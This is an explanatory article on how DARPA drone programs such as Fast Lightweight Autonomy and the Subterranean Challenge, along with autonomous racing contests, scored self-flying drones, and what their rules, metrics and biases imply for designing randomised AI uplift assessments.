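# Drone autonomy competitions and DARPA programs as precedents for measuring autonomous flight

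## What is an AI uplift assessment, and why look at flight contests?

An AI uplift assessment is an experiment that measures AI uplift, the difference between what people can build or do with an AI model and what comparable people can without it. Someone might want to measure uplift in autonomous flight, in which a drone senses, plans and steers without a human pilot. The software for this is hard to write, and AI models now write a great deal of software.

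Since 2015, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, and a handful of racing organisers have sent self-flying drones through warehouses, caverns, urban training ranges and racecourses, and scored the results. None of them set out to measure AI uplift, but their courses, rules and scores are the nearest precedents for the flying half of such an experiment.

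### Measuring what a tool adds

Suppose forty pairs of engineering students each have to program a small drone to fly through four gates in a sports hall. A random draw gives twenty pairs access to an AI model and leaves twenty without. Every pair gets the same drone, the same two weeks and one run, meaning one scored attempt at the course. Twelve of the twenty pairs with the model clear all four gates, a success rate of 60%. Seven of the twenty without it do so, which is 35%. The uplift is the difference:

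60% − 35% = 25 percentage points

This example is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real trials. With groups this small, chance could change the result substantially. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +55 points, so the experiment could not rule out that the model had no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, calls for a p-value below 0.005 before researchers announce a new effect, which is a stricter threshold than most fields use. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference.) If the true success rates were 60% and 35%, the organisers would need roughly a hundred pairs in each group for an 80% chance of meeting that threshold.

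The random draw matters as much as the numbers, because if the students had chosen for themselves, the keener or more skilled pairs might have picked the model, and their better flights would have looked like uplift. *Principles and Guidelines* makes the general point that a correlation between AI use and better performance does not by itself establish that one caused the other. Problems can also arise after a fair draw. Pairs in the group without the model may secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured difference, or the developer may update the model halfway through the fortnight, which makes it unclear which version the result describes.

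The word "uplift" is used inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the UK AI Safety Institute has tied uplift studies to harmful uses by bad actors, while OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next. The word also suggests a gain, though the difference between two groups can be zero or negative. The paper proposes stating the result in a full sentence that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its interval, the comparison group and the period. For the students, that sentence would be: "Among pairs of engineering students programming a four-gate flight, access to the model changed the success rate by 25 points (−5 to 55), compared with pairs who had no model, over two weeks." Researchers already run trials like this in other fields. In RAND's *Investigating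 the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, for instance, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half with AI tools and half without.

### From a camera image to the motors

The students in the example have to write autonomy software, the programs that turn sensor readings into motor commands. When DARPA described Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA), its program for quick flight through clutter, it counted sensing, perception, planning and control as autonomy, but not the aircraft itself. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, lists perception, state estimation, planning and control as the parts where racing speeds cause difficulty. Following one camera image through a real drone shows how these parts depend on each other. Foehn, Brescianini and colleagues (2021) programmed this drone for AlphaPilot, a 2019 race without human pilots, and describe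 it in their paper *AlphaPilot*.

The camera takes sixty images a second. A neural network first estimates how likely each pixel is to show the corner of a racing gate. When several gates are in view, any four corners might form a gate, so the network also produces small arrows along the gates' edges, pointing from each corner to the next one on the same gate. A second step uses the arrows to group the corners by gate.

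The software also uses the same image for state estimation, which works out the drone's own position, speed and orientation. It relies on visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with acceleration and rotation readings from a small onboard sensor. This method measures movement from the starting point, so its errors accumulate as drift. Fast flight makes the drift worse, because the view changes so much between images that the program loses the features it was tracking. To correct the drift, the software combines the odometry with a laser reading of height and the detected corners of the gates, which are fixed in place. It does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements according to how reliable each one is.

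All this takes about 130 milliseconds, according to Foehn and colleagues, and a drone flying at 8 metres per second travels about a metre in that time. The software therefore uses the newest motion readings to project the drone's estimated position forward to the present. It then computes a path through the next few gates that is close to the fastest possible, and recalculates it whenever the drone passes a gate or the estimated gate positions shift. Fifty times a second, the software compares the drone's estimated position with the path and calculates the thrust and rotation needed to close the gap. A flight controller converts these into motor speeds.

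This drone had no satellite positioning, a condition engineers call GPS-denied, which is why so much of the work goes into state estimation. Laboratories can avoid the problem with motion capture, which uses external cameras to measure a drone's position in a room very precisely. Purdue University's *Purdue twins win racing competition for fixed-wing drones* describes a hall where cameras in the rafters track anything that moves to the millimetre. A drone that receives those measurements in flight hardly needs to estimate its position. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, call it unfair to compare such a drone with human pilots, who have only the view from the drone's own camera.

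Their racing system, Swift, also shows that the four parts need not be separate. It replaces the planner and controller with a single neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A simulator scored the network's commands by how far the drone advanced towards the next gate and whether that gate stayed in the camera's view, and training adjusted the network towards higher scores. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that goes further and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Because these drones have no separate planner, an assessment can't score their parts one by one to learn whether an AI model helps more with planning than with control.

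### Flying performance and builders' improvement

A contest measures how well a finished system flies, while an uplift assessment measures how much a tool changed what the system's builders achieved. The two can rank the same teams in opposite order. For example, a veteran laboratory's drone might finish a course in 20 seconds with or without an AI model. Two beginners might finish the same course in 50 seconds with a model's help, when without it they would have hit the first gate. The laboratory wins the race, but all of the uplift belongs to the beginners. Race times can't show that uplift, because it depends on how the beginners would have done without the model. An uplift assessment therefore includes a group that works without the model, whose results are used to estimate this.

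Human baselines can cause the same confusion. A human baseline is a person's result on the same task, and in the drone contests that person was nearly always a pilot with a remote control. An uplift assessment needs a baseline from people who write the software without AI help. A drone's win over a champion pilot is evidence about the software, but it doesn't show whether the programmers had or needed any help.

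Identical hardware doesn't make the teams comparable either. Many organisers give every team a standard drone so that results differ mainly through software, but the teams still differ in skill, money and time. Contests even widen those differences on purpose. Foehn and colleagues report that more than 400 teams took part in AlphaPilot's qualification tests, from which the organisers took the best nine to the races. That is a sensible way to find a winner, but it is close to the opposite of the random draw needed for an experiment with two comparable groups.

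### What contest organisers have already had to settle

*Aerial Field Robotics* (2024), another survey, credits several of these contests with speeding up research on robust self-flying drones. The contests are of more practical use to someone designing an uplift assessment, because their organisers have had to choose tasks, define success, find human baselines and keep comparisons fair, all with real drones that can crash.

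What a good score means depends on the task. AlphaPilot's organisers disclosed the gate positions only to within about three metres, so teams could not rely on a memorised path. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) recounts that testers in DARPA's FLA program moved obstacles between runs in a warehouse so that teams could not fit their software to one layout. In an uplift assessment, an AI model might help a team tune its software to a single known track without helping it build a drone that copes elsewhere. Even an otherwise flawless trial on that track could give what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

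Defining success takes some care. According to Norton and Yanco, FLA counted a drone without GPS as having reached its goal if it was inside a cylinder of about 12 metres' radius around the target. In the Subterranean Challenge (SubT), a DARPA contest in searching underground spaces, a team scored a point for an object only if it identified the type correctly and reported its position to within five metres, according to DARPA's *SubT*. Such thresholds would also affect an uplift figure. If the criterion is so loose that nearly every team in both groups meets it, or so strict that almost none does, the difference between the groups shrinks towards zero, however much the AI model helped.

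The organisers went to different lengths to set baselines and make comparisons fair. FLA's testers had a pilot fly the common drone by remote control with 1.4 kilograms of added weight, to match what the teams' drones carried. FLA teams shared an airframe but chose their own sensors and processors, whereas AlphaPilot supplied both the airframe and the sensors. The AI Grand Prix, a race series founded by the American defence company Anduril, allows no hardware changes. SubT ran two competitions side by side. In one, teams brought robots of their own design, so scores reflected mechanical engineering as much as software. In the other, teams submitted only software, which ran in a simulator.

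| Program or contest | Dates | Organiser | Task | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA) | 2015–2018 | DARPA | Fly to a goal through clutter without GPS; in later experiments, also return | Share of runs that reach the goal and that return; average speed |
| Subterranean Challenge (SubT) | 2017–2021 | DARPA | Search underground spaces and report objects | Points for objects of the right type placed within 5 m |
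| OFFSET | 2017–2021 | DARPA | Carry out urban missions with a swarm of air and ground robots under human command | Scale of the mission: swarm size, area, duration |
| AlphaPilot | 2019 | Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League | Fly through a sequence of gates, alone on the course | Course time, with three attempts per race |
| Swift races | 2022 | Swift's developers, at the University of Zurich and Intel Labs | Fly three laps against a human pilot | Races won; lap times |
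| A2RL drone championship | April 2025; January 2026 | Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and Drone Champions League | In 2025, fly two laps of an 11-gate track with one camera | Fastest time; knockout races against human pilots |
| AI Grand Prix | 2026 | Anduril with Drone Champions League, Neros Technologies and JobsOhio | Fly through gates, first in a simulator and then on a standard drone | Fastest valid time through all gates |

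SubT held its final in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021 (DARPA, 2021). OFFSET ran six field experiments after starting in 2017 (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). A2RL's second season closed in January 2026 (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The organisers of the AI Grand Prix planned its final in Ohio for November 2026, after a September qualifier on real drones. Between the two events, Brejlová wrote in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, an article on a Czech team that had come through the qualifier, that the final was less than a month away.

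OFFSET fits the last column badly. DARPA's *OFFSET* lists swarm size, area and duration as test variables, but organisers could raise these to make a mission harder, and teams were not scored on them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of one of the program's swarm systems, reduces a whole field experiment to a yes-or-no question, whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. A yes would be a striking demonstration, but a yes-or-no result makes it hard to measure the difference between two groups of builders.

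The people who built the Swift drone also arranged its races. In A2RL, by contrast, the organisers supplied the drones, set the track and chose the hall, and the teams had to accept them. An AI developer that measures the uplift from its own model is in the same position as Swift's builders, because it has a say over both the model and the test.

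## How did DARPA compare three teams' autonomy on the same drone?

In Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA), the people who built the drones did not run the tests. Three teams wrote autonomy software: the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with the research laboratory Draper, and the company Scientific Systems. Norton and Yanco, of a robot-testing centre at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, published the test method and the pooled results in 2025. DARPA funded their work.

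DARPA wanted a small drone to fly at up to 20 metres per second, over distances of up to a kilometre, on a ten-minute mission, without GPS, a remote pilot or a good map. All the software had to run on board, on 20 watts of computing power. In Phase 1, from 2015 to 2017, the three teams attempted the same tasks so that DARPA could compare them.

### A common airframe with different sensors

Each team started with the same commercial airframe, motors, propellers and open-source autopilot (the circuit board that handles low-level flight control), so no team could win simply by building a faster aircraft. The drone could produce thrust equal to 2.8 times its weight and fit through doors and windows.

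The teams chose different sensors, though. Penn used a pair of cameras for state estimation and a lidar, a laser rangefinder, to find obstacles. The lidar measured distances in a single plane, so the team put it on a nodding mount that swept the plane up and down to build a 3D map. The MIT and Draper drone, described in *NanoMap* (Florence, Carter and colleagues, 2018), took its obstacle data mainly from a depth camera, using one camera model outdoors and another indoors. Scientific Systems judged collision risk by how quickly an obstacle grew in the camera's view.

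These choices also affected how the aircraft flew, because a heavier payload left less thrust for braking and turning. *Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* (Mohta, Liu and colleagues, 2017), Penn's account of its first drone, gives a calculated thrust-to-weight ratio of about 2.4 with the airframe carrying a battery and a kilogram of sensors and computing.

FLA therefore compared packages of sensors, processors and software on a shared airframe. According to DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017), some teams did better indoors and others among trees or across open ground, depending on both their sensors and their algorithms. When one drone beat another in the woods, observers could not tell from the result alone whether the lidar or the planner made the difference.

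### Telling a drone where to go, and checking that it arrived

Without GPS, the testers could not give the drone coordinates. They modeled the task on a soldier with a compass and a possibly inaccurate paper map, who knows roughly which way to walk and what to look for at the end.

For each task, every team received the same mission file, so none had an advantage from knowing the site better. The file contained the distance and compass bearing from start to goal, a satellite picture with a line drawn between them, and the dimensions and photographs of the target. It also set a height limit, for example 4.3 metres, which stopped drones from avoiding trees and buildings by flying over them.

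The drone took off from a platform printed with square markers that its downward camera could read. Another marker stood six metres away, in line with magnetic north. The drone worked out its heading from these markers, turned to the bearing in the mission file and set off. A heading error of one degree puts the drone about 17 metres off its line after a kilometre. To help the drone on the last stretch, the testers put a red object at the goal, either a utility vehicle or a barrel with hazard labels, and another at the start for the return flight.

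The goal zone was a cylinder around the target, about 12 metres in radius and about 5 metres high. Three synchronised cameras stood around it, with their views overlapping inside it. If the drone appeared in all three pictures at the same moment, it was in the zone. This check needed no extra equipment on board and did not rely on the drone's own position estimate, which was one of the things under test.

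Penn's drift measurements help show how demanding the zone was. On a hand-flown test of just over 60 metres, the team's state estimate ended less than 0.6 metres off, an error of about 1%. On a faster hand-flown test of more than 100 metres, the error was around 2 metres, or 2%. If those rates held over a kilometre, a drone with 1% drift would finish 10 metres from the goal, just inside the zone. One with 2% drift would finish 20 metres away and would have to spot the red object to correct its error. Mohta, Sun and colleagues report in *Experiments in Fast, Autonomous, GPS-Denied Quadrotor Flight* (2018) that Penn's later software did this, using the barrel's colour, shape and apparent size to update the goal's position.

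The same zone allowed much more error, relative to the distance flown, on a short course. Penn's warehouse course was about 65 metres long, so a 12-metre radius covered almost a fifth of its length. The camera check also gave only a yes or a no, so a drone that stopped a metre outside the cylinder scored the same as one that crashed on take-off.

### Four experiments, scored in two stages

Phase 1 had four experiments. In the first, the drone only had to reach the goal. In the other three, it also had to fly back, and Norton and Yanco count reaching the goal and returning separately.

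| Experiment | Setting | Reached the goal | Also returned to start | Returned, as a share of those that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2016 | Mock warehouse in a Massachusetts hangar | 71 of 120 (59%) | Not required | – |
| 2, November 2016 | Open ground, dense tree lines, a container or building to avoid | 39 of 136 (29%) | 19 of 136 (14%) | 49% |
| 3, January 2017 | Denser natural terrain, tree canopy, structures to fly through | 91 of 253 (36%) | 38 of 253 (15%) | 42% |
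| 4, May 2017 | Woods, open tarmac and a cluttered indoor space, in Florida | 49 of 303 (16%) | 23 of 303 (8%) | 47% |

Across experiments 2 to 4, 179 runs reached the goal, and 80 of those (45%) also returned. The share of these runs that returned stayed fairly steady between experiments, while the share of all runs that reached the goal varied from 16% to 36%. Most failures happened on the way out. In experiment 4, 254 runs ended before the goal, 26 reached it but failed on the way back, and 23 completed the round trip.

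The return leg had a higher success rate (45%) than the outward leg (26%), even though drift keeps accumulating on the way home. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because the runs that reached the goal came disproportionately from better software, easier tasks and drones whose sensors were working well that day. Some drones may also have reused the maps they made on the way out. The pooled counts are not enough to separate these explanations, so they do not show that flying back was easier in itself.

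With only a round-trip score, experiments 2 and 3 look almost the same, at 14% and 15%, but first-stage success rose from 29% to 36%, although a difference of that size could be chance. Two-stage scoring also helps when a task is very hard. Only 8% of runs in experiment 4 completed the round trip, which made it hard to distinguish a weak team from a very weak one. Twice as many runs completed the first stage, so the testers had more successes to compare.

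DARPA's public account of the last experiment makes the results look better than the table does. DARPA reported that in each morning and afternoon session, at least one team flew the mission autonomously and returned to or near the start. Eight such flights over the four days would be enough to make that true. Norton and Yanco counted 23 full successes at the event and 280 runs that fell short of full success.

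In experiment 4, each team had a 20-minute slot per task and tried to fit in as many runs as possible, with spare drones ready to replace broken ones. A team that crashes quickly can therefore contribute more runs to the pooled success rate than a team that flies well. For example, if a strong team succeeds in four of five four-minute runs and a weak team succeeds in two of twenty one-minute runs, the pooled success rate is 6 out of 25, or 24%, although the average of the two teams' rates is 45%.

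Reporting each team separately would solve this, but Norton and Yanco anonymise the results. Penn published its own in the journal version of its first paper, again with Mohta as lead author. That paper lists 28 runs in the first FLA test, of which 22 succeeded (79%). If all 28 are among Norton and Yanco's 120 runs, the other two teams together succeeded in 49 of 92 (53%), and the pooled rate of 59% hides a large gap between Penn and the other teams.

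### The pilot's missing results

The success rate fell from 59% in the first experiment to 16% in the last, but the courses became harder each time, so the drop does not show that the software got worse. The published results include no fixed reference course that would separate progress in the software from changes in difficulty.

The human baseline could have helped with this, since the testers recorded how a remote pilot did on each task with the common drone and its 1.4 kilograms of added weight. If the pilot had taken twice as long per metre in experiment 4 as in experiment 1, for instance, that would have shown roughly how much harder the later courses were for the same airframe. The baseline would also have shown whether any task was too hard for a skilled human, in which case a drone's failure at that task would mean less.

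Norton and Yanco describe how the testers collected this baseline but don't report its results, and neither do DARPA's announcements of the tests. Readers therefore know that 16% of runs reached the goal in experiment 4, but not whether a pilot would have reached it in 30% or 100% of runs.

### Average speed leaves out the failures

FLA's second metric was average speed. The testers took the approximate length of the shortest route around the obstacles and divided it by the time the drone needed:

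average speed = length of shortest practical route ÷ flight time

If the shortest route is 100 metres and the drone takes 20 seconds, it scores 5 metres per second, even if it flew 160 metres at 8 metres per second. This suits a navigation test because a drone gets no credit for flying fast in the wrong direction, and the testers need only a stopwatch and a plan of the course.

The testers calculated average speed only for successful runs. They recorded a halfway speed if the drone reached the goal and a round-trip speed if it also came back. A drone that hit a tree at 15 metres per second did not affect the speed results. A team that completed two of ten runs at 8 metres per second and crashed in the rest would therefore have a much higher average speed than a team that completed nine of ten at 3. This problem may have affected FLA's results. Between experiments 2 and 4, the highest average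 speed rose from 5.5 to 7.5 metres per second, while the share of runs reaching the goal fell from 29% to 16%. Better software may explain the rise in speed, but so might a few fast flights on the easier tasks.

This bias could reverse the result of an uplift assessment. Suppose five of twenty pairs of students finish a course without an AI model, all at 6 metres per second. With the model, five pairs again finish at 6, and seven weaker pairs who would otherwise have crashed finish at 3. The finishers' average speed drops from 6 to 4.25 metres per second, even though more than twice as many pairs succeed. Counting every failure as zero gives averages of 1.5 without the model and 2.55 with it, which ranks the two groups correctly. That rule still scores a near miss the same as a crash at the start, so it works best alongside the success rate.

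The published average speeds are also well below the program's target of 20 metres per second. DARPA's *FLA Program Takes Flight* (2016) announced that the quadcopters had reached that target, but the test showed only that the common drone could fly that fast while carrying cameras and other sensors. The drones flew slowly when they avoided obstacles by themselves. For the four experiments that followed, Norton and Yanco give highest average speeds of 8.5 metres per second in experiment 1, 5.5 in experiment 2 and 7.5 in experiment 4. For experiment 3, they instead report that the program achieved autonomous flight at 20 metres per second, but they don't describe the course. A top speed can be higher than the average over a whole route, so the figures can both be correct, but only the average measures how fast a drone got through the obstacles.

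Penn's drone flew reliably at up to around 18 metres per second, according to the team's 2018 paper, on preset 300-metre straight lines across an open field with no obstacles. Above that speed, it began to lose height because its motors had reached their limit. In the warehouse, it reached 7 metres per second in an empty aisle. MIT and Draper's drone was faster among obstacles. Florence and colleagues report speeds of up to 10 metres per second in forest and 8 in a warehouse.

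Clutter slows a drone partly because it must be able to stop within the space it knows to be clear. The braking distance is

d = v² ÷ 2a

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with braking at 10 metres per second squared, the drone needs 20 metres, which is about as far as Penn expected its sensors to detect obstacles. In practice the limit was lower. Penn's planner could search only a fairly small map fast enough to be useful, and the drone always had to be able to stop before the map's edge. Mohta and colleagues name map size as one of the factors that kept their speeds down, and in 2017 they still described 20 metres per second through clutter as a future goal.

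### Moving the obstacles indoors and leaving them outdoors

In experiment 1, the testers moved the obstacles and changed the start positions between runs. The teams knew which kinds of obstacles to expect, how wide the openings could be and roughly what the task involved, such as one forced change of aisle with a 45-degree turn. They did not know the layout. For Penn, a task counted as complete only after three successful runs on different layouts.

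In experiment 2, the testers kept the layout of each course the same. Norton and Yanco explain that light and wind already varied enough outdoors. A line of trees would also have been hard to move.

Changing light tests a drone's camera-based navigation and gusts test its control, but neither changes the route. The gap in the trees stays in the same place, so a team that has watched its drone miss the gap twice can adjust the software. DARPA describes researchers doing this in experiment 4, returning to their tents after a failure, editing the algorithms on laptops and launching again. If teams did the same in experiment 2, each course was unseen only for the first run. A success on the sixth run could be partly due to changes made after the previous five, and the published totals do not separate first runs from later ones.

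This limits what we can infer from the counts about new places. Experiment 2 had 136 runs but only seven tasks, so the teams together averaged about 19 runs per task. For judging how well the software would work in a different wood, the sample is closer to seven than to 136. Experiment 1 is better evidence of generality, but only across different arrangements of scaffolding and boxes in one hangar. The series as a whole is the strongest evidence, because the teams had to fly their drones in a warehouse, then in woodland, and then in a mixture of both, where success rates were lowest.

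Penn's three-success rule tends to inflate success rates, because a team that stops at its third success always ends on a success. If a team's true success rate on a task is 50%, its recorded rate will average about 58%. Penn did not always stop at three, and succeeded on all five of its flights in the empty corridor, but four of its seven tasks show exactly three successes. An assessor can get an unbiased rate for each task by fixing the number of runs in advance.

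### What went wrong on Penn's drone

According to Penn's list of runs for experiment 1, its drone completed all three runs of a sparse slalom, three of four in a tight slalom, and three of five in a corridor with boxes. It did worst when the first aisle was blocked and it had to move sideways into the next, succeeding in one of three runs.

The cause was an error in state estimation. As the drone slid sideways past the obstacle, its cameras lost every feature they had been tracking. When it entered the second aisle, the new features were near the other end, too far away for the software to judge their distance accurately. The position estimate jumped and the estimated heading drifted. Because the goal was distant, even a small heading error made the drone miss by a wide margin. On the 45-degree version of the task, the drone succeeded in all three attempts because it could already see part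 of the second aisle as it approached.

Drift also appeared on straight flights. The floor was smooth and almost featureless, so the cameras tracked obstacles, shelves and even the ceiling, much of it far ahead. The two cameras were only 20 centimetres apart, too close to measure such distances well, so the software misjudged how far the drone had moved between images. In some cases the drone missed the goal. The floor was one of the hardest parts of the course, and an organiser choosing a hall might easily overlook it.

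Penn responded by building acceleration readings directly into its visual odometry. *Robust Stereo Visual Inertial Odometry for Fast Autonomous Flight* (Sun, Mohta and colleagues, 2017) reports that a drone using the new system made a round trip of more than 700 metres through woods and a warehouse with about 3 metres of drift, less than 0.5% of the distance. The flight is impressive, but it is a single success that the team chose to present. In experiment 4, which covered similar terrain, 23 of 303 runs made it back.

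Planning also caused failures. Penn's earlier planner did not fully account for the drone's current motion when searching for a new path. If an obstacle suddenly appeared, the planner sometimes found no path, and the drone made a blind emergency stop. According to Mohta and colleagues, some of those stops ended in a crash. The team replaced the planner with one that searches only for movements the drone can make from its current speed and direction.

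For the MIT and Draper team, drift also caused errors in the drone's map. A drone that misjudges its own movement misplaces the obstacles it saw a moment ago, and may steer into a wall that its map shows further to the left. Correcting the position estimate can make this worse, because the older part of the map no longer matches the new position. In simulated emergency stops, Florence and colleagues found that a sudden correction of half a metre led to crashes in 18% of flights, and corrections of two metres or more led to crashes in over half of flights. When the software also updated its record of past positions, the crash rate stayed below 5%. The team used this method on most of its flights in experiment 4.

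These accounts come from the teams' own papers. Norton and Yanco's totals do not give causes, so a drone that hit a tree counts the same as one that got lost, and both happened in experiment 4. DARPA describes drones that stopped and hovered for no obvious reason, one that took a wrong turn into another clearing, and several that a safety pilot had to take over before they flew out of bounds or hit something.

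*Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) gives a fuller account of a more recent forest test in little space. In a medium-density forest, 10 of 15 flights with the original system succeeded. Of the five failures, two came from leaves that the drone had blown up from the ground, one from a collision with a tree, one from a numerical error in the planner and one from unstable flight. The paper also records 12 collisions with branches and foliage, only one of which ended a flight, and an average speed of 0.76 metres per second against a target of 1. It explains that the researchers did not test the original system at 2 metres per second because they feared damaging the drone, so readers can tell that only slow flights were attempted.

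### Phase 2 gave up the comparison

In Phase 2, from 2017 to 2018, DARPA told each team to concentrate on its own strengths. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes flights by two of the three teams at a mock town in Georgia. MIT and Draper's drone flew outdoors between buildings, using fewer sensors than before and relying on a single camera as much as possible. It mapped the streets, labelled roads, buildings and cars, and could send pictures of the cars to a handheld device. Penn's drone flew in through a second-storey window with inches to spare, searched rooms along a hallway, went down a stairwell and left by a door.

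The teams also no longer shared the same hardware. Penn's new drone was about half the size of the old one and less than half its weight, with a purpose-built computer because the Phase 1 equipment was too heavy. Penn's stairwell flight and MIT and Draper's street map can't meaningfully be ranked against each other. Comparing either team with its own Phase 1 results is almost as hard, because both the task and the drone had changed.

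DARPA had good reasons for the change, since it was paying for new capabilities and a contest built around one larger airframe might never have produced a drone small enough for a stairwell. But its account of Phase 2 lists what the drones did without giving the number of attempts or the success rate. Norton and Yanco leave Phase 2 out of their results because DARPA had not designed that phase's tests for side-by-side comparison.

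## How did the Subterranean Challenge score a search of unknown spaces?

DARPA stopped comparing the FLA teams once they no longer shared the same hardware. In the Subterranean Challenge (SubT), hardware differed far more because each team brought its own mix of robots that walked, rolled or flew. DARPA still ranked all the teams on one scale, the number of hidden objects each team found. That count did not show how much the drones, the autonomy software or the human supervisor contributed to a team's score.

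The scenario was a rescue in which a small group of people sent robots to look around a collapsed mine, a damaged underground station or a cave before entering. DARPA hid objects that might matter to rescuers, such as mannequins standing in for survivors, mobile phones, backpacks, ropes and gas-filled rooms. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, whose team CERBERUS won the 2021 final, describe its rules in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). Each team had 30 minutes to set up and 60 minutes to search for 40 objects. Only robots could enter the course, and only one human supervisor could send them commands or look at their data. The robots had no GPS, and because the walls blocked radio signals, they often worked out of contact for minutes at a time.

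### One report that scores and one that fails

A report gave an object's type and its coordinates, measured from a gate at the course entrance. It earned a point if the type was right and the position was within five metres of the true one:

error = √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

where Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences between the reported and true coordinates.

Suppose a supervisor reports a backpack 3 metres too far along the course, 3 metres too far left and 1 metre too high. The error is √(9 + 9 + 1), or 4.4 metres, so the report scores. If the reported position is 4 metres too far along instead of 3, the error is 5.1 metres and the report fails. A report that gives the exact position but identifies the backpack as a helmet also fails.

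In *UAVs Beneath the Surface*, Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues (2022) describe similar cases from the final. Their team, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, came from the Czech Technical University in Prague and Laval University. One of its drones located a drill to within 1.3 metres but labelled it a backpack. The supervisor saw the drill in the attached picture and corrected the label. The drones also located a mannequin to within 2.9 metres, but the software labelled it a cube and sent the wrong picture. The supervisor could not identify the object, so the team earned no points for it despite the good position estimate.

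The drone may misjudge both its own position and the object's position relative to it, and both errors contribute to the total position error. For an air vent in the final, the drone's estimate of its own position was off by 1.9 metres and its estimate of the vent's relative position by 4.6 metres. The two errors partly cancelled, leaving a total of 3.1 metres. If they had been in the same direction, the total would have been 6.5 metres, too far off to score.

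As in FLA, the position error caused by a wrong heading grew with distance. A heading error of one degree at the gate would use up the five-metre allowance after 286 metres. To avoid this, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB measured points on its robots with a surveying instrument before sending them in.

DARPA limited the number of reports so that teams could not simply guess. According to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), the limit was 40 reports for 20 objects in the earlier events and 45 reports for 40 objects in the final. Teams in the earlier events also lost a point for reporting the same object twice, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021). Supervisors learned during the run whether a report had scored, so they could correct and resubmit a failed one while they had reports left. CERBERUS used all 45 of its reports in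 the final and scored with 23 of them.

### From a coal mine to the Kentucky final

The first event, in August 2019, took place in research mines in Pittsburgh. Team Explorer, from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State universities, won with 25 points, according to the U.S. Department of War, and the runner-up scored 11. The urban event followed in February 2020 at an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State, where Explorer came second. The pandemic forced DARPA to cancel the physical cave event planned for that August, so it encouraged teams to practise in caves near home.

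The final, in September 2021, combined the tunnel, urban and cave environments in one course inside a Kentucky cavern. The single entrance led down a sloping tunnel to a junction with a separate opening to each section. The course was 880 metres long, and DARPA divided it into 28 sectors to track the teams' progress.

Eight teams had two half-hour practice runs before a one-hour scored run. DARPA rearranged the course after each practice run and banned teams from reusing their maps. It also kept teams that were waiting for their scored run away from those that had finished. But the human supervisors directing the robots still remembered what they had seen. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, report how this helped CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. In each practice run, the team lost a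 walking robot on the same railway tracks. In the scored run, the supervisor steered the next robot away from the approach to the tracks, and it explored the station platform and the tunnel beyond.

| Team | Score out of 40 |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| MARBLE | 18 |
| Explorer | 17 |
| CoSTAR | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 |
| Robotika | 2 |

CERBERUS and CSIRO tied at 23 points, and the tie-break rule favored the team that had scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS had scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO with 25 seconds left, so CERBERUS received $2 million and CSIRO $1 million. CSIRO would have come second even without its last point.

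Each team had only one scored run, so chance may have influenced the ranking. As a rough guide, if each team had an independent 50% chance of scoring each object, two equally good teams would finish between three and four points apart on average, and five or more points apart nearly a third of the time. CSIRO and MARBLE finished five points apart. Actual scores may vary even more, because a robot that falls over early can miss every object in its section.

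### What the score left out

A team scored the same for finding a mannequin as for finding a rope, although rescuers would care far more about a survivor. Points earned early counted the same as points earned late, except in a tie. DARPA did not deduct points for lost robots. CSIRO tied for the highest score even though it had lost three of its four ground robots by the end of its run. Two had fallen over, and one had come off its tracks and blocked a narrow tunnel.

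*Into the robotic depths* (2023), a later analysis by DARPA's organisers Chung, Orekhov and Maio, compared the teams on other measures and considered how the results would change with a limit other than five metres. According to a summary by Kottege and colleagues, CSIRO had the map with the smallest deviation from the true layout, the greatest map coverage and the highest share of reports that scored. CSIRO would have won if DARPA had ranked teams by any of those measures.

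Explorer came fourth with 17 points, despite exploring the most sectors according to its own account, *Exploring the Most Sectors at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals* (Cao, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023). That claim is compatible with CSIRO's lead in map coverage, because a team can enter many sectors without mapping each one fully. For instance, one of CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's drones entered six sectors but explored only three. For a rescue team that mainly needs a route through a mine, Explorer's run might have been more useful than its score suggests.

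CSIRO's robots passed near 31 of the 40 objects, and the team scored 23 of those, or 74%. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that MARBLE's robots came near 25 objects and the team scored 18, or 72%. The two teams may have defined "near" differently, but the figures suggest that CSIRO finished ahead mainly because its robots reached more of the course. Once a robot was close to an object, the two teams were about equally likely to score it. An assessor who saw only the totals of 23 and 18 might wrongly conclude that CSIRO had better object-recognition software.

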